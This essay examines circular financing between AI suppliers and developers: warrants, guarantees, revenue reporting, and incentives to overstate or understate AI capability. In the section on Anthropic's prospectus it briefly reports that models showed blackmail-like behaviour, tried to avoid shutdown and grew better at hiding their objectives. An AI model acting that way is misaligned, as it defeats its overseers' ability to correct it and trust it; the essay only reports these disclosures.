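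Warrants follow a similar rule. A supplier that gives a customer a warrant must estimate the warrant's value on the grant date and deduct that amount from revenue as the customer makes the purchases that earn the shares. If a supplier sells $20 billion of chips and adds a warrant worth $2 billion on the grant date, it reports $18 billion of revenue. If its share price then rises and the customer receives shares worth $10 billion, the supplier still reports $18 billion, and existing shareholders bear the $8 billion that was not deducted.

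The warrant AMD granted OpenAI could be worth $96 billion at AMD's final target price, but AMD's share price was far lower when it granted the warrant, and nobody knew whether OpenAI would meet the conditions. The amount deducted from AMD's revenue is therefore much smaller than what OpenAI may eventually receive.

### Paper gains on private shares

A company with a small stake in a private business can generally keep the stake in its accounts at cost, but must write it down if it loses value. If the business sells similar shares at a different price, the company revalues its whole stake at that price and records the difference as a gain or loss. A new investor who buys 2% of an AI developer can therefore change the reported profit of every supplier that already holds shares in it.

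A stock market flotation replaces these occasional revaluations with a daily public market price. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and expected trading to begin the next day. Anthropic wrote in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of its prospectus before the pricing, that its non-voting Class N shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". Voting rights can affect how an investor accounts for its stake, because an investor with significant influence over a company usually has to report its share of that company's losses, while an investor without such influence reports changes in the value of its shares.

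These gains have recently been small for Nvidia. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the company's net gain on shares at $1.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, after a $1 billion loss on shares without a market price. That added about 2% to the $77.5 billion of operating income Nvidia reported for the quarter.

Changes in valuation can outweigh everything else in an AI developer's accounts. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), so almost all of the net loss came from outside its operations. A company can report a loss like this because investors have become more optimistic about it. If it has issued securities that convert into its own shares, a higher share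 price can increase the cost it records for them. The net loss is therefore a very poor measure of whether Anthropic's customers cover its costs.

### Backlog and guarantees

Some of the largest numbers in circular deals barely appear on the balance sheet. A supplier's backlog, for instance, is reported in the notes to its accounts. The backlog includes a contract only if the supplier thinks the customer will probably pay, and it excludes sales that the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. Deciding whether the customer will probably pay takes a lot of judgement when the customer is an AI developer that has to grow several times over to afford what it ordered.

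Suppliers have to publish their total backlog but not the customers behind it. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Anthropic's two largest compute deals, with Google and Amazon, each appear in the supplier's filings only as part of a larger total. SpaceX, a smaller supplier, listed its Anthropic contract separately in its prospectus, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of Google's cloud backlog came from Anthropic, which Google partly owns, until Anthropic published its side of the deal.

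Anthropic disclosed minimum commitments to three of its suppliers when it filed to go public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists them as $121.3 billion for Google, about $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. These are take-or-pay commitments, though Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Until then, the commitments generally stay off its balance sheet.

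A guarantor has to record a liability for the value of its promise and for the losses it expects, so the common description of guarantees as off the balance sheet is only roughly right. Suppose a supplier gives a guarantee capped at $10 billion and expects a 5% chance of having to pay $4 billion. It would record a liability of about $200 million, the expected payment, and disclose the $10 billion cap only in the notes.

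The liability is smallest when people are most optimistic about AI. If confidence collapsed, the liability would grow just as the supplier's sales were falling. Banks call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a guarantor is most likely to have to pay when it can least afford to.

Nvidia's maximum exposure under all its guarantees reached $118 billion in October 2026, up from $108.5 billion three months earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Federal Reserve counted more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments across seven large technology companies, along with $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets. EconoTimes notes in its account of the Fed's report that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Companies have to repay debt, whereas they get something useful in return for most commitments, and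 many guarantees never cost them anything.

### Gross and net revenue: the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers also have some choice in how they report sales. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's Claude models through a partner's cloud platform, such as Amazon's, and the platform keeps, say, $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and a $20 expense. OpenAI would report only the $80 it receives on certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Both companies end up with $80, but Anthropic reports 25% more revenue.

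How much revenue a developer reports from a sale depends on whether it is the principal or an agent. A principal controls the product, is responsible for delivering it, and reports the full price. An agent helps somebody else make the sale and reports only its own share. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which they are, depending partly on their contracts.

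In April 2026 OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's annualised revenue was "inflated", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Gizmodo reported that OpenAI believed Anthropic was overstating its $30 billion figure by about $8 billion. At $22 billion, Anthropic would have been behind OpenAI, which was then at about $24 billion.

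That correction looks too large. It would remove 27% of Anthropic's revenue, but in September a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that reporting net revenue would reduce the total by only 6% to 10%, which is $2 billion to $3 billion on $30 billion. Anthropic may have sold more through partners in April than in September, and Axios's source may have wanted to help Anthropic, just as Dresser wanted to help OpenAI. But the difference is big enough that I would want to see OpenAI's calculations before believing its figure.

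OpenAI later used the gross method itself. In September several news outlets reported that its annualised revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that the figure was $50 billion on OpenAI's usual method. The higher number came from information OpenAI had shared with investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. Mills says both companies' methods comply with US accounting rules, so Dresser's claim of inflation was weak, though the point about comparability was fair.

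Annualised revenue can also differ widely from a year's actual revenue, because a company calculates it by taking its sales for a recent month or quarter and multiplying them to fill twelve months. If monthly sales rise evenly from nothing to $1 billion over a year, the company ends the year with annualised revenue of $12 billion and actual revenue of about $6 billion. Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was about $4.6 billion, when it was announcing an annualised figure of over $9 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that 董静 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*. OpenAI expected actual revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, half the annualised figure it hoped to reach by December.

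Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said after Dresser's memo that neither company reported revenue "on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit", according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. Anthropic's prospectus has since allowed a partial check. In July 2026 the company announced annualised revenue of $65 billion. Its unaudited accounts for July to September show revenue of $16.96 billion, equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, so the July claim held up under Anthropic's gross method of reporting revenue.

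For circular financing, who pays matters more than whether Anthropic reports revenue gross or net. A business that buys Claude through Amazon is an outside customer under either method. Gross reporting increases Anthropic's reported revenue, but it doesn't count a supplier's investment as a sale.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue its own money could explain

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier. Its revenue in the last three of those months was $115.8 billion. The investment figure is about half the revenue figure but covers three times as long, so the comparison doesn't show that half of Nvidia's sales are circular.

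Nvidia's revenue for the last two quarters together was $212 billion. Even if every dollar of the $58.1 billion had come back as chip orders in those six months, it would have paid for 27% of sales:

$58.1 billion ÷ ($96.2 billion + $115.8 billion) ≈ 27%.

Adding the first quarter's revenue would make the share smaller, as would counting only the money that returns to Nvidia. Nvidia says its investments focus on "frontier labs, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies", and even the labs have to pay for staff, electricity and buildings. If 40 cents of each dollar came back to Nvidia, as in the invented pension fund example, about $23 billion would return, or 11% of the six months' revenue.

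These percentages measure how much of Nvidia's revenue its own cash could have paid for, not how much revenue it would have lost without the investments. That loss could be close to zero if other investors would have invested instead. It could also exceed 27%, because money from shareholders helps a company borrow. If lenders will lend a neocloud $3 for every $1 that shareholders put in, an investment of $1 billion can support $4 billion of purchases.

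The $118 billion of guarantees explains very little of Nvidia's revenue so far. Most of the guaranteed amount is for the Ohio site, where the guarantee hasn't taken effect yet and is meant to support future sales. Nvidia's forecasts and future orders are therefore better evidence than its past sales of whether its demand is becoming more circular. Its commitments to neoclouds, however, fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October.

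Most of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from customers that don't need its financing. Hyperscalers account for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing. These companies make large profits from advertising, software and online shopping, but they buy some of the chips to serve OpenAI and Anthropic, in which they hold shares. Nvidia's sales to Amazon can therefore be ordinary even though Amazon's own sales to Anthropic are circular.

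Nvidia can afford its investments. It made $141 billion of operating income in the two quarters, more than twice what it spent on shares in nine months. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, accepts this but told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because weaker AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in customers. A third exposure is Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. That is more than three years of Nvidia's cost of goods sold at the current rate.

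Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia when it published these results, told analysts that judging whether to finance a customer's data centre takes "a lot of work". Kisner expected her to be slightly more cautious than Jensen Huang, who had made most of the deals. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, so that forecast may no longer apply.

### What Anthropic owes and who can pay it

In its amended prospectus of 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, almost all for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is 55 times its revenue for the first half of the year, $16.28 billion, but the obligations cover almost two decades.

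The near-term bills are a better test. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than the $67.8 billion it would earn if sales stayed at their third-quarter level. It expects $451.6 billion of the total to fall due before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise 57% from its third-quarter level to cover that compute bill alone, before paying salaries or the cloud platforms' share of sales.

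Growth of 57% would be modest by Anthropic's recent standards, since its third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. But Anthropic's customers can leave their contracts much more easily than Anthropic can leave its own. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. Many customers can cut back or stop with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic's backlog of customer contracts was about $10.8 billion, little more than 1% of what it has since committed to spend.

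AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) classifies $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of an earlier total of $895.4 billion in commitments, as arrangements that Anthropic may be able to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, so it expects to do better about nine times in ten. That is reassuring only if the company's estimate of the odds is reliable, and Amodei himself described demand as difficult to forecast.

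Under the deals of November 2025 and April 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could invest at most $70 billion in Anthropic, which owes the three of them at least $276.2 billion. Even if they invest the maximum and Anthropic uses all of it to pay them, roughly three-quarters of what it owes has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

Anthropic found some of those other investors through its flotation. The 956 million new shares, at $83 each, were worth about $79.4 billion before fees, more than its bill for the first 12 months. Most of its spending in the first half needed no outside money, because customers covered nearly all of its operating costs, leaving an operating loss of $693 million.

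Its third-quarter results are further evidence of real demand. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Short-term compute costs "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts, according to the prospectus, as quoted by Rijo. A company ordering compute only to please its investors would have little reason to pay extra for more. But some of the extra capacity could have been for training new models, so it doesn't prove that customers wanted all of it.

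### The comparison with the telecom boom

In its November 2026 report, the Federal Reserve compared the data-centre expansion with the broadband investment boom that began in the 1990s. Critics of circular financing usually have in mind Lucent and Nortel, two makers of telephone and network equipment from that period. Both lent new telecom companies the money to buy their equipment. The loans helped raise sales while investors were willing to fund the borrowers. When that funding ran out, many borrowers went bankrupt, and the equipment makers lost customers and loan repayments at the same time. Winstar, one of Lucent's borrowers, failed in 2001.

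Nvidia's support for OpenAI and the neoclouds resembles this. These customers couldn't easily borrow so much on their own credit, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt all of them at once. The resemblance is weaker for Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, which can pay with income from their other businesses. EconoTimes reports that, according to the Fed, hyperscalers' strong cash flows had limited their need for debt until 2026. This difference is shrinking as they borrow more. Borrowing for advanced computing projects had passed $680 billion by October, about five times the total for 2023.

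Much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s was still useful years after the crash, when internet traffic caught up with it. AI chips lose value much faster, so if a crash left GPUs idle for ten years, they would be worth little by the time customers arrived. Buildings and power connections last longer, and the Ohio guarantee covers them but not the chips.

Smith separates the worry that circular deals inflate revenue from the worry that they tie the companies' fortunes together. His distinction between vendor financing and round-tripping addresses only the first. Lucent's loans were vendor financing, because its customers wanted and used its equipment, but Lucent still lost a great deal of money. Paulo Carvao, a Harvard researcher whom Smith quotes from a Bloomberg article, makes a similar point about AI companies. He says they have "tangible products and customers", but their spending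 is growing faster than their revenue from those customers.

### Why outsiders struggle to measure demand

Central banks mostly worry that nobody can tell how much demand would survive without the deals. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, writes in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The review adds that interlinked ownership and mutual purchasing commitments make AI financing opaque, and that markets would be vulnerable if adoption of AI disappointed. Saying that demand is hard to gauge is a weaker claim than saying it is false, but it is harder to rebut with a supplier's strong sales, because the ECB says outsiders can't interpret those sales.

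The Fed described the US banking system as sound but warned that fast-growing debt and complex financing could create vulnerabilities. In a New York Fed survey in September and October 2026, 87% of 23 market participants named AI among the leading potential shocks to financial stability, up from 50% of 20 in the spring. These samples are too small to measure opinion precisely, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance alone.

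Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of "intrinsic demand" for one developer. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development, according to Kahn. Customers paid Anthropic $16.28 billion, more than the two combined. By that measure, outside demand was large enough to pay for its compute.

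But only a fifth of that compute went to serving customers. The rest went towards future models, which Anthropic builds because it expects them to be better and to sell. If it stopped expecting that, it could cut most of its compute spending, as far as its contracts allow, and still serve all its current customers. Its suppliers' sales therefore depend heavily on what people believe AI will be able to do next, and would do so even if no supplier had invested in Anthropic.

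## Why suppliers and developers gain from optimistic claims, and when they gain from modest ones

When investors come to believe that AI will soon do more, a supplier-investor gains in two ways. Its shares in the developer become more valuable, and the developer, which can now raise more money, orders more compute. A simple formula adds the two together:

supplier-investor's gain = s × ΔV + m × ΔQ

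Here s is the supplier's share of the developer, ΔV is the rise in the developer's value, m is the supplier's profit margin, and ΔQ is the rise in the developer's orders from that supplier. An ordinary investor, such as a pension fund, gains only s × ΔV, and a supplier with no shares in the developer gains only m × ΔQ.

The following example is illustrative, though its figures resemble Nvidia's position with OpenAI. A chip maker owns 3.5% of a developer worth $850 billion and earns a 75% margin on its chips. An impressive capability claim raises the developer's value by 10% and leads it to order another $10 billion of chips:

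gain on shares: 3.5% × $85 billion ≈ $3.0 billion

gain on orders: 75% × $10 billion = $7.5 billion.

Most of the chip maker's gain of about $10.5 billion comes from selling chips. Nvidia would want people to be optimistic about AI even if it had never bought a share in OpenAI, so circular financing adds to an incentive that was already large.

The shares matter more to a cloud company with a bigger stake. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at $60.6 billion in February 2026. A 10% rise in Anthropic's value would have added about $6 billion to that. At an assumed 30% margin on cloud services, Amazon would have needed $20 billion of extra orders to make the same profit.

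The shares also matter more when chips are scarce, because the developer's order then replaces another customer's and adds little profit.

A supplier that guarantees a developer's obligations has another reason to want optimism about that developer. Nvidia's guarantee of the Ohio leases ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, so anything that improves lenders' opinion of OpenAI could release Nvidia from a commitment worth up to $105 billion.

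All of these gains depend on people believing the claim. If they stop, the rise in the share price disappears, but the chip maker keeps its profit on chips the developer has already received and paid for. An exaggeration that people believe for a year can therefore be profitable, unless the supplier itself provided the money for the chips.

### The lost check

A bank that lends to an AI developer has to judge whether the developer's claims about its future are true. If the bank lends $100 for a year at 10% interest and would recover nothing after a default, it needs at least a 91% chance of repayment to break even. If a chip maker sells the developer $100 of chips on credit, and the chips cost $25 to make, it needs only a 25% chance of payment. A supplier with a high margin can therefore sensibly accept claims that a bank would reject, provided the supplier couldn't have sold the chips to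 someone else for cash.

Owning shares in the customer weakens the check further. A supplier that only sells on credit can act on its doubts by asking for a deposit or shortening the payment terms. If a supplier that also owns shares in the customer does this and other people notice, it lowers the value of those shares.

Grogan makes a similar argument about costs. An ordinary venture investor presses a company to spend less on infrastructure, but Grogan says this discipline "disappears entirely" when the investor also sells the infrastructure. Grogan thinks this led American developers to use more compute than they needed, and cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported training a competitive model for under $6 million. "Entirely" is too strong, because Anthropic also has shareholders that sell it no chips or compute and still want its cloud bills to be low. Grogan also wrote in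 March 2026 that the circular financing structure was collapsing, but a month later Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to $65 billion more in Anthropic.

Noah Smith makes a better objection in an essay that Asia Times republished. He points out that if OpenAI fails, Nvidia "takes two hits", because it loses both a customer and the value of its shares in OpenAI. Nvidia therefore has more reason than an ordinary supplier to find out whether OpenAI's prospects are real.

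Smith is right about what Nvidia wants to know in private, but once Nvidia owns the shares, it has little reason to publish any doubts it finds. Losing this check therefore mainly hurts outsiders, who could once learn something from a supplier's willingness to extend credit.

They also learn less from the investment itself. Normally, a company that spends $30 billion on shares must think they are worth about that much. But Nvidia's OpenAI shares may in effect cost it as little as $7.5 billion, if the money comes back as orders for chips it couldn't have sold elsewhere. In that case, the purchase shows only that Nvidia values the shares at $7.5 billion or more. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, warns of the same problem when it says circular deals can "inflate demand signals".

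### Developers, staff, cloud companies and lenders

AI developers have the most direct interest in optimistic claims because they sell their own shares. Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 when it went public. If a capability claim had raised the price by 10%, the sale would have brought in another $7.9 billion, enough to pay for almost six weeks of its compute over the following year.

Executives and staff who hold shares gain personally from optimistic claims. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a paper on exaggerated AI claims by Chinese companies, draws on two older ideas in finance. The first is that managers whose pay depends on the short-term share price have a reason to promote a story instead of making an expensive investment. The second is that companies that struggle to raise outside money have more reason than others to manage their market value. The second idea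 fits AI developers well because they need a great deal of outside money. The first fits less well because they are also making enormous investments.

Anthropic's governance removes some of this pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), filed to take the company public, a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the directors. Shareholders who dislike a cautious forecast therefore can't easily replace the people who made it, though those people may still lose money on their own shares.

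Cloud companies gain from optimistic claims as both suppliers and shareholders. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that AI companies would "increasingly" be "customers of each other", according to Quartz. Microsoft and Nvidia both own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so a claim that one developer has overtaken the other may only move value between two of their investments. Both companies gain more reliably from claims that AI as a whole is advancing. Google's interest is also mixed, because Anthropic is its competitor too.

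Lenders ought to be sceptical of optimistic claims, since they earn no more than the agreed interest however well the developer does. But a supplier's promise, such as Nvidia's capacity agreements with neoclouds, can make them less inclined to check those claims. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others.

Lenders also have reason to welcome optimism after they have lent. Chicago Booth's *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) describes a loop in which purchase commitments support companies' valuations, valuations support borrowing, and borrowing pays for more building. A borrower in this loop often needs a new loan to repay an old one, so if confidence falls before it gets the new loan, the existing lender may not get its money back. Chicago Booth estimates that specialist compute providers have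 borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) calls the Western AI expansion "financed on confidence" and predicts that a disappointment would cut funding just as competition becomes fiercer.

### What economic theory predicts

A company that benefits from optimism won't necessarily make optimistic claims, because its audience knows about this incentive and can discount what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two main ways economists model this. One assumes that a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, and the other allows the speaker to say anything.

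*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model in which the speaker can say anything. Economists call this cheap talk, since the speaker gives up nothing by talking and nobody can verify the words. For example, a developer might know its unreleased AI's score on a scale from 0 to 100, while investors start out thinking every score equally likely. The developer would like investors to believe a figure 10 points higher than the true score. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't work, because investors would subtract 10.

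At best, the developer can send two messages that investors will believe. It calls the system "modest" if the score is below 30 and "strong" if it is above 30. Investors who hear "modest" assume 15 and those who hear "strong" assume 65, the middle of each range. A developer whose true score is exactly 30 would like investors to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference. It prefers "modest" with any lower score and "strong" with any higher score, so it has no reason to lie. But investors learn only whether the score is above or below 30.

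If the developer wanted them to be wrong by 25 points or more, investors could learn nothing from its messages. Crawford and Sobel show that, in general, talk is more informative when the speaker and listener want similar things.

A developer that is about to sell shares may want the highest price, whatever the truth is. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture compares this to asking job applicants whether they're good employees, which is useless because they all say yes. When developers have this motive, the theory predicts that they will all make bold forecasts and that sensible investors will ignore them. A developer that has made a real breakthrough then loses out because no one believes it.

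Real audiences often don't know exactly how biased a speaker is, unlike the investors in these models. A viewer who hears a chip maker's chief executive praise an AI developer may not know that the chip maker owns part of it, and so won't discount the praise enough. Guarantees and warrants with secret terms create the same problem. Circular deals can therefore mislead people even when the claims are no bolder than before.

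Lying usually carries some penalty, such as a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. In the lying-costs model, speakers generally still overstate, and listeners can correct for most of it. But the speakers with the best news all make the highest claim, so listeners can't tell which of them has the best news. A bold forecast from a leading developer would then be reasonable evidence that the developer is near the front, but poor evidence of how far ahead it is.

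Paul Milgrom's work on disclosure is the more useful theory for claims that an audience can check. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) begins with an investor who is considering a company's new shares and has just watched an impressive demonstration of its technology. The demonstration is real, but the company chooses what to include in it.

Suppose four developers score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a benchmark, and each can publish its true score or say nothing. If all four keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 60, so the developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. Buyers then assume that the silent pair average 40, so the developer with 50 publishes as well. The last developer can stay silent, but buyers now know that it has the lowest score, so competition has revealed the truth about all four without any law requiring it.

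This works only if buyers know that each developer ran the test, notice when a score is missing, and infer that it was weak. There are hundreds of AI benchmarks, and few buyers notice which ones a developer has left out. In that case, disclosure theory predicts that developers will not publish weak results. It also predicts that they will stay silent when publishing would hurt them, for instance by helping a rival.

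Exaggeration is likely to be most common in forecasts and in companies' claims about their own use of AI, because outsiders can't check these. With published benchmark scores and live demonstrations, the bigger danger is that companies choose to show only favorable results.

### What limits exaggeration

A developer that repeatedly raises money from the same investors has more to lose from a false claim, because if they catch it exaggerating this year, they'll believe it less in every later funding round. This deterrent is weaker when the company is about to run out of money, since there may be no later round, or when its executives expect to sell their shares before anyone finds out. It also does little to discourage exaggerated forecasts for 2035, which investors can't check for years.

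Rivals have a strong interest in exposing each other. In April 2026, OpenAI's revenue chief attacked Anthropic's revenue figures. Her correction looks too large, but investors learned from it that the two companies counted sales differently. But developers compete mainly over which of them is ahead. They all gain when investors expect AI to transform the economy, so well-informed insiders are less likely to challenge claims about the whole industry.

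Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less, are more willing to dispute the optimistic case as a whole. Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game* reports that Michael Burry, famous for betting against the US housing market in 2008, revealed in December 2025 that he was shorting Nvidia. He cited its support for customers' purchases. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since roughly doubled, which doesn't prove him wrong about the financing but shows how expensive such a bet can become. Short sellers also profit from pessimism, so their claims need checking too. And they can't easily bet against private companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic both were at the time.

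Investors may not reward circular deals as such. Smith notes that Nvidia's share price didn't visibly jump after it announced its plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Its shares fell in July 2026 on reports of the larger guarantee. If these deals make claims about AI more persuasive, that effect doesn't outweigh shareholders' other concerns.

### Reasons to understate

A developer sometimes gains by describing its AI as less capable, and safety rules are one reason. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic describes capability thresholds that trigger extra security measures and restrictions on use. The thresholds cover the production of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research such as AI development. A developer that decides its model falls just short of a threshold avoids paying for those measures and may also avoid delaying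 a release.

To address this, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to publish risk reports, with some redactions, and to seek review by independent experts. The evaluator METR has since criticised one of those reports for understating how quickly AI was speeding up the company's research.

A developer that writes its own safety rules can change them, so it has less need to understate what its models can do. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how Anthropic loosened its scaling policy. From the start, the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet its safety requirements, but it also let the company revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. Anthropic dropped the pause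 commitment in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that each change came at a higher valuation. But Anthropic's valuation rose at almost every funding round, so any series of changes would fit that pattern. The timing is a reason to look for evidence that investors influenced the decision, but it isn't evidence of that itself.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with thresholds for developers' revenue and spending. If the test were based only on capability, a developer could gain by describing its model modestly, but billions of dollars of spending would be much harder to hide. A contract can create a similar temptation if it gives one party money or rights when AI reaches a milestone, because the other party then gains by denying that AI has reached it.

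Liability has a less predictable effect, because it can discourage a company from mentioning a danger in one document and push it to disclose the same danger in another. If a developer says its model could help someone attack a power grid, and somebody does, a court may ask why it released the model. This encourages modest language. But a company that sells shares without disclosing a serious danger may have to answer to its shareholders. The State of AI, a small technology site, argues that talk of existential risk used to have few consequences for Anthropic and helped it stand out from competitors, whereas officers and directors sign a prospectus.

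### How Anthropic's prospectus treats danger

Companies selling shares may also want to look ordinary, since many large investors prefer predictable businesses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems with controlling AI as routine. He thinks Anthropic wants to "sound as much as possible like a normal company" and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

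The wording partly supports him. The filing discusses concerns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic also acknowledges such concerns "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Reporting that some people have these concerns is weaker than saying that the company shares them. The sentence also includes no probability, although Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

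The rest of the filing doesn't look much like a normal company's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 for Meta when it went public. They fill 93 of the 335 pages, according to Ortutay. Length alone proves little, because these pages also cover staff retention and opposition to data centres. But Anthropic also discloses that its models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to avoid being shut down. It says they have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well it controls them "may decline as a result". In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, an expert told CBS News that "this is not an ordinary technology risk".

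Another complaint, made by Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, is that the filing presents danger to the world as danger to Anthropic's business and says little about the risks to everyone else. That's a fair description, but a risk-factor section is meant to tell investors how they could lose money. Any company would write it this way, so it's poor evidence of what Anthropic wanted to hide.

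Amodei's other writing is a better comparison. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", which is much more direct than the filing. But he also criticises language that sounds like religion or science fiction and asks for a sober discussion of risk. He wrote this months before the flotation, so conviction, as well as investors, may have influenced Anthropic's restrained tone.

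Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) fits this view, reporting that a draft of the filing called the returns on safety spending unclear and stressed the need to keep releasing models. Yet the filing also describes Anthropic's expensive refusal to give the Pentagon permission for every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

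The prospectus makes bold claims about capability. By Mowshowitz's own account, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He is right about how the filing handles extinction, but "downplaying" doesn't fit its account of what current models have already done. A company can be bold about what its AI can do and guarded about where that might lead, and most investors would probably like that combination.

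### Are warnings advertising?

Contrary to Mowshowitz's complaint, some critics suspect that developers exaggerate danger because a dangerous product sounds powerful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and set up a programme to help others fix the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing" (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). Ortutay, who isn't hostile to Anthropic, writes that AI's enormous risk and potential are in some ways its "main selling point".

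A true warning can also be an advertisement. The Mythos announcement showed that Anthropic had a model good enough to find the flaws. But it also included benchmark results, and Anthropic could have published those alone if it had only wanted to impress people. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, which makes the warning more credible than words alone would have. It may have given up fewer sales than it seems, though, because Anthropic has admitted to underestimating how much compute it needed, and a company short of compute can't serve every customer anyway.

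In Ding's model, a laboratory finds real evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. A warning lets other people protect themselves, but a rival may infer from it that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

The following example uses illustrative numbers that satisfy Ding's equations. Suppose laboratories make 1,000 dangerous discoveries, 600 of them at advanced laboratories. The rival gains from speeding up only if it believes there's at least a 40% chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory. Advanced laboratories publish 8% of their 600 discoveries, which makes 48 warnings, and the others publish 18% of their 400, which makes 72. Exactly 40% of the 120 warnings come from advanced laboratories, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings, or 60 times.

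Suppose the reward for publishing rises by half, perhaps because warnings have become good publicity, and there are 180 warnings instead of 120. All of them are true, and 40% still come from advanced laboratories, so an observer who studied only the warnings would see no change in who issues them. But the rival speeds up after three-quarters of them, or 135 times.

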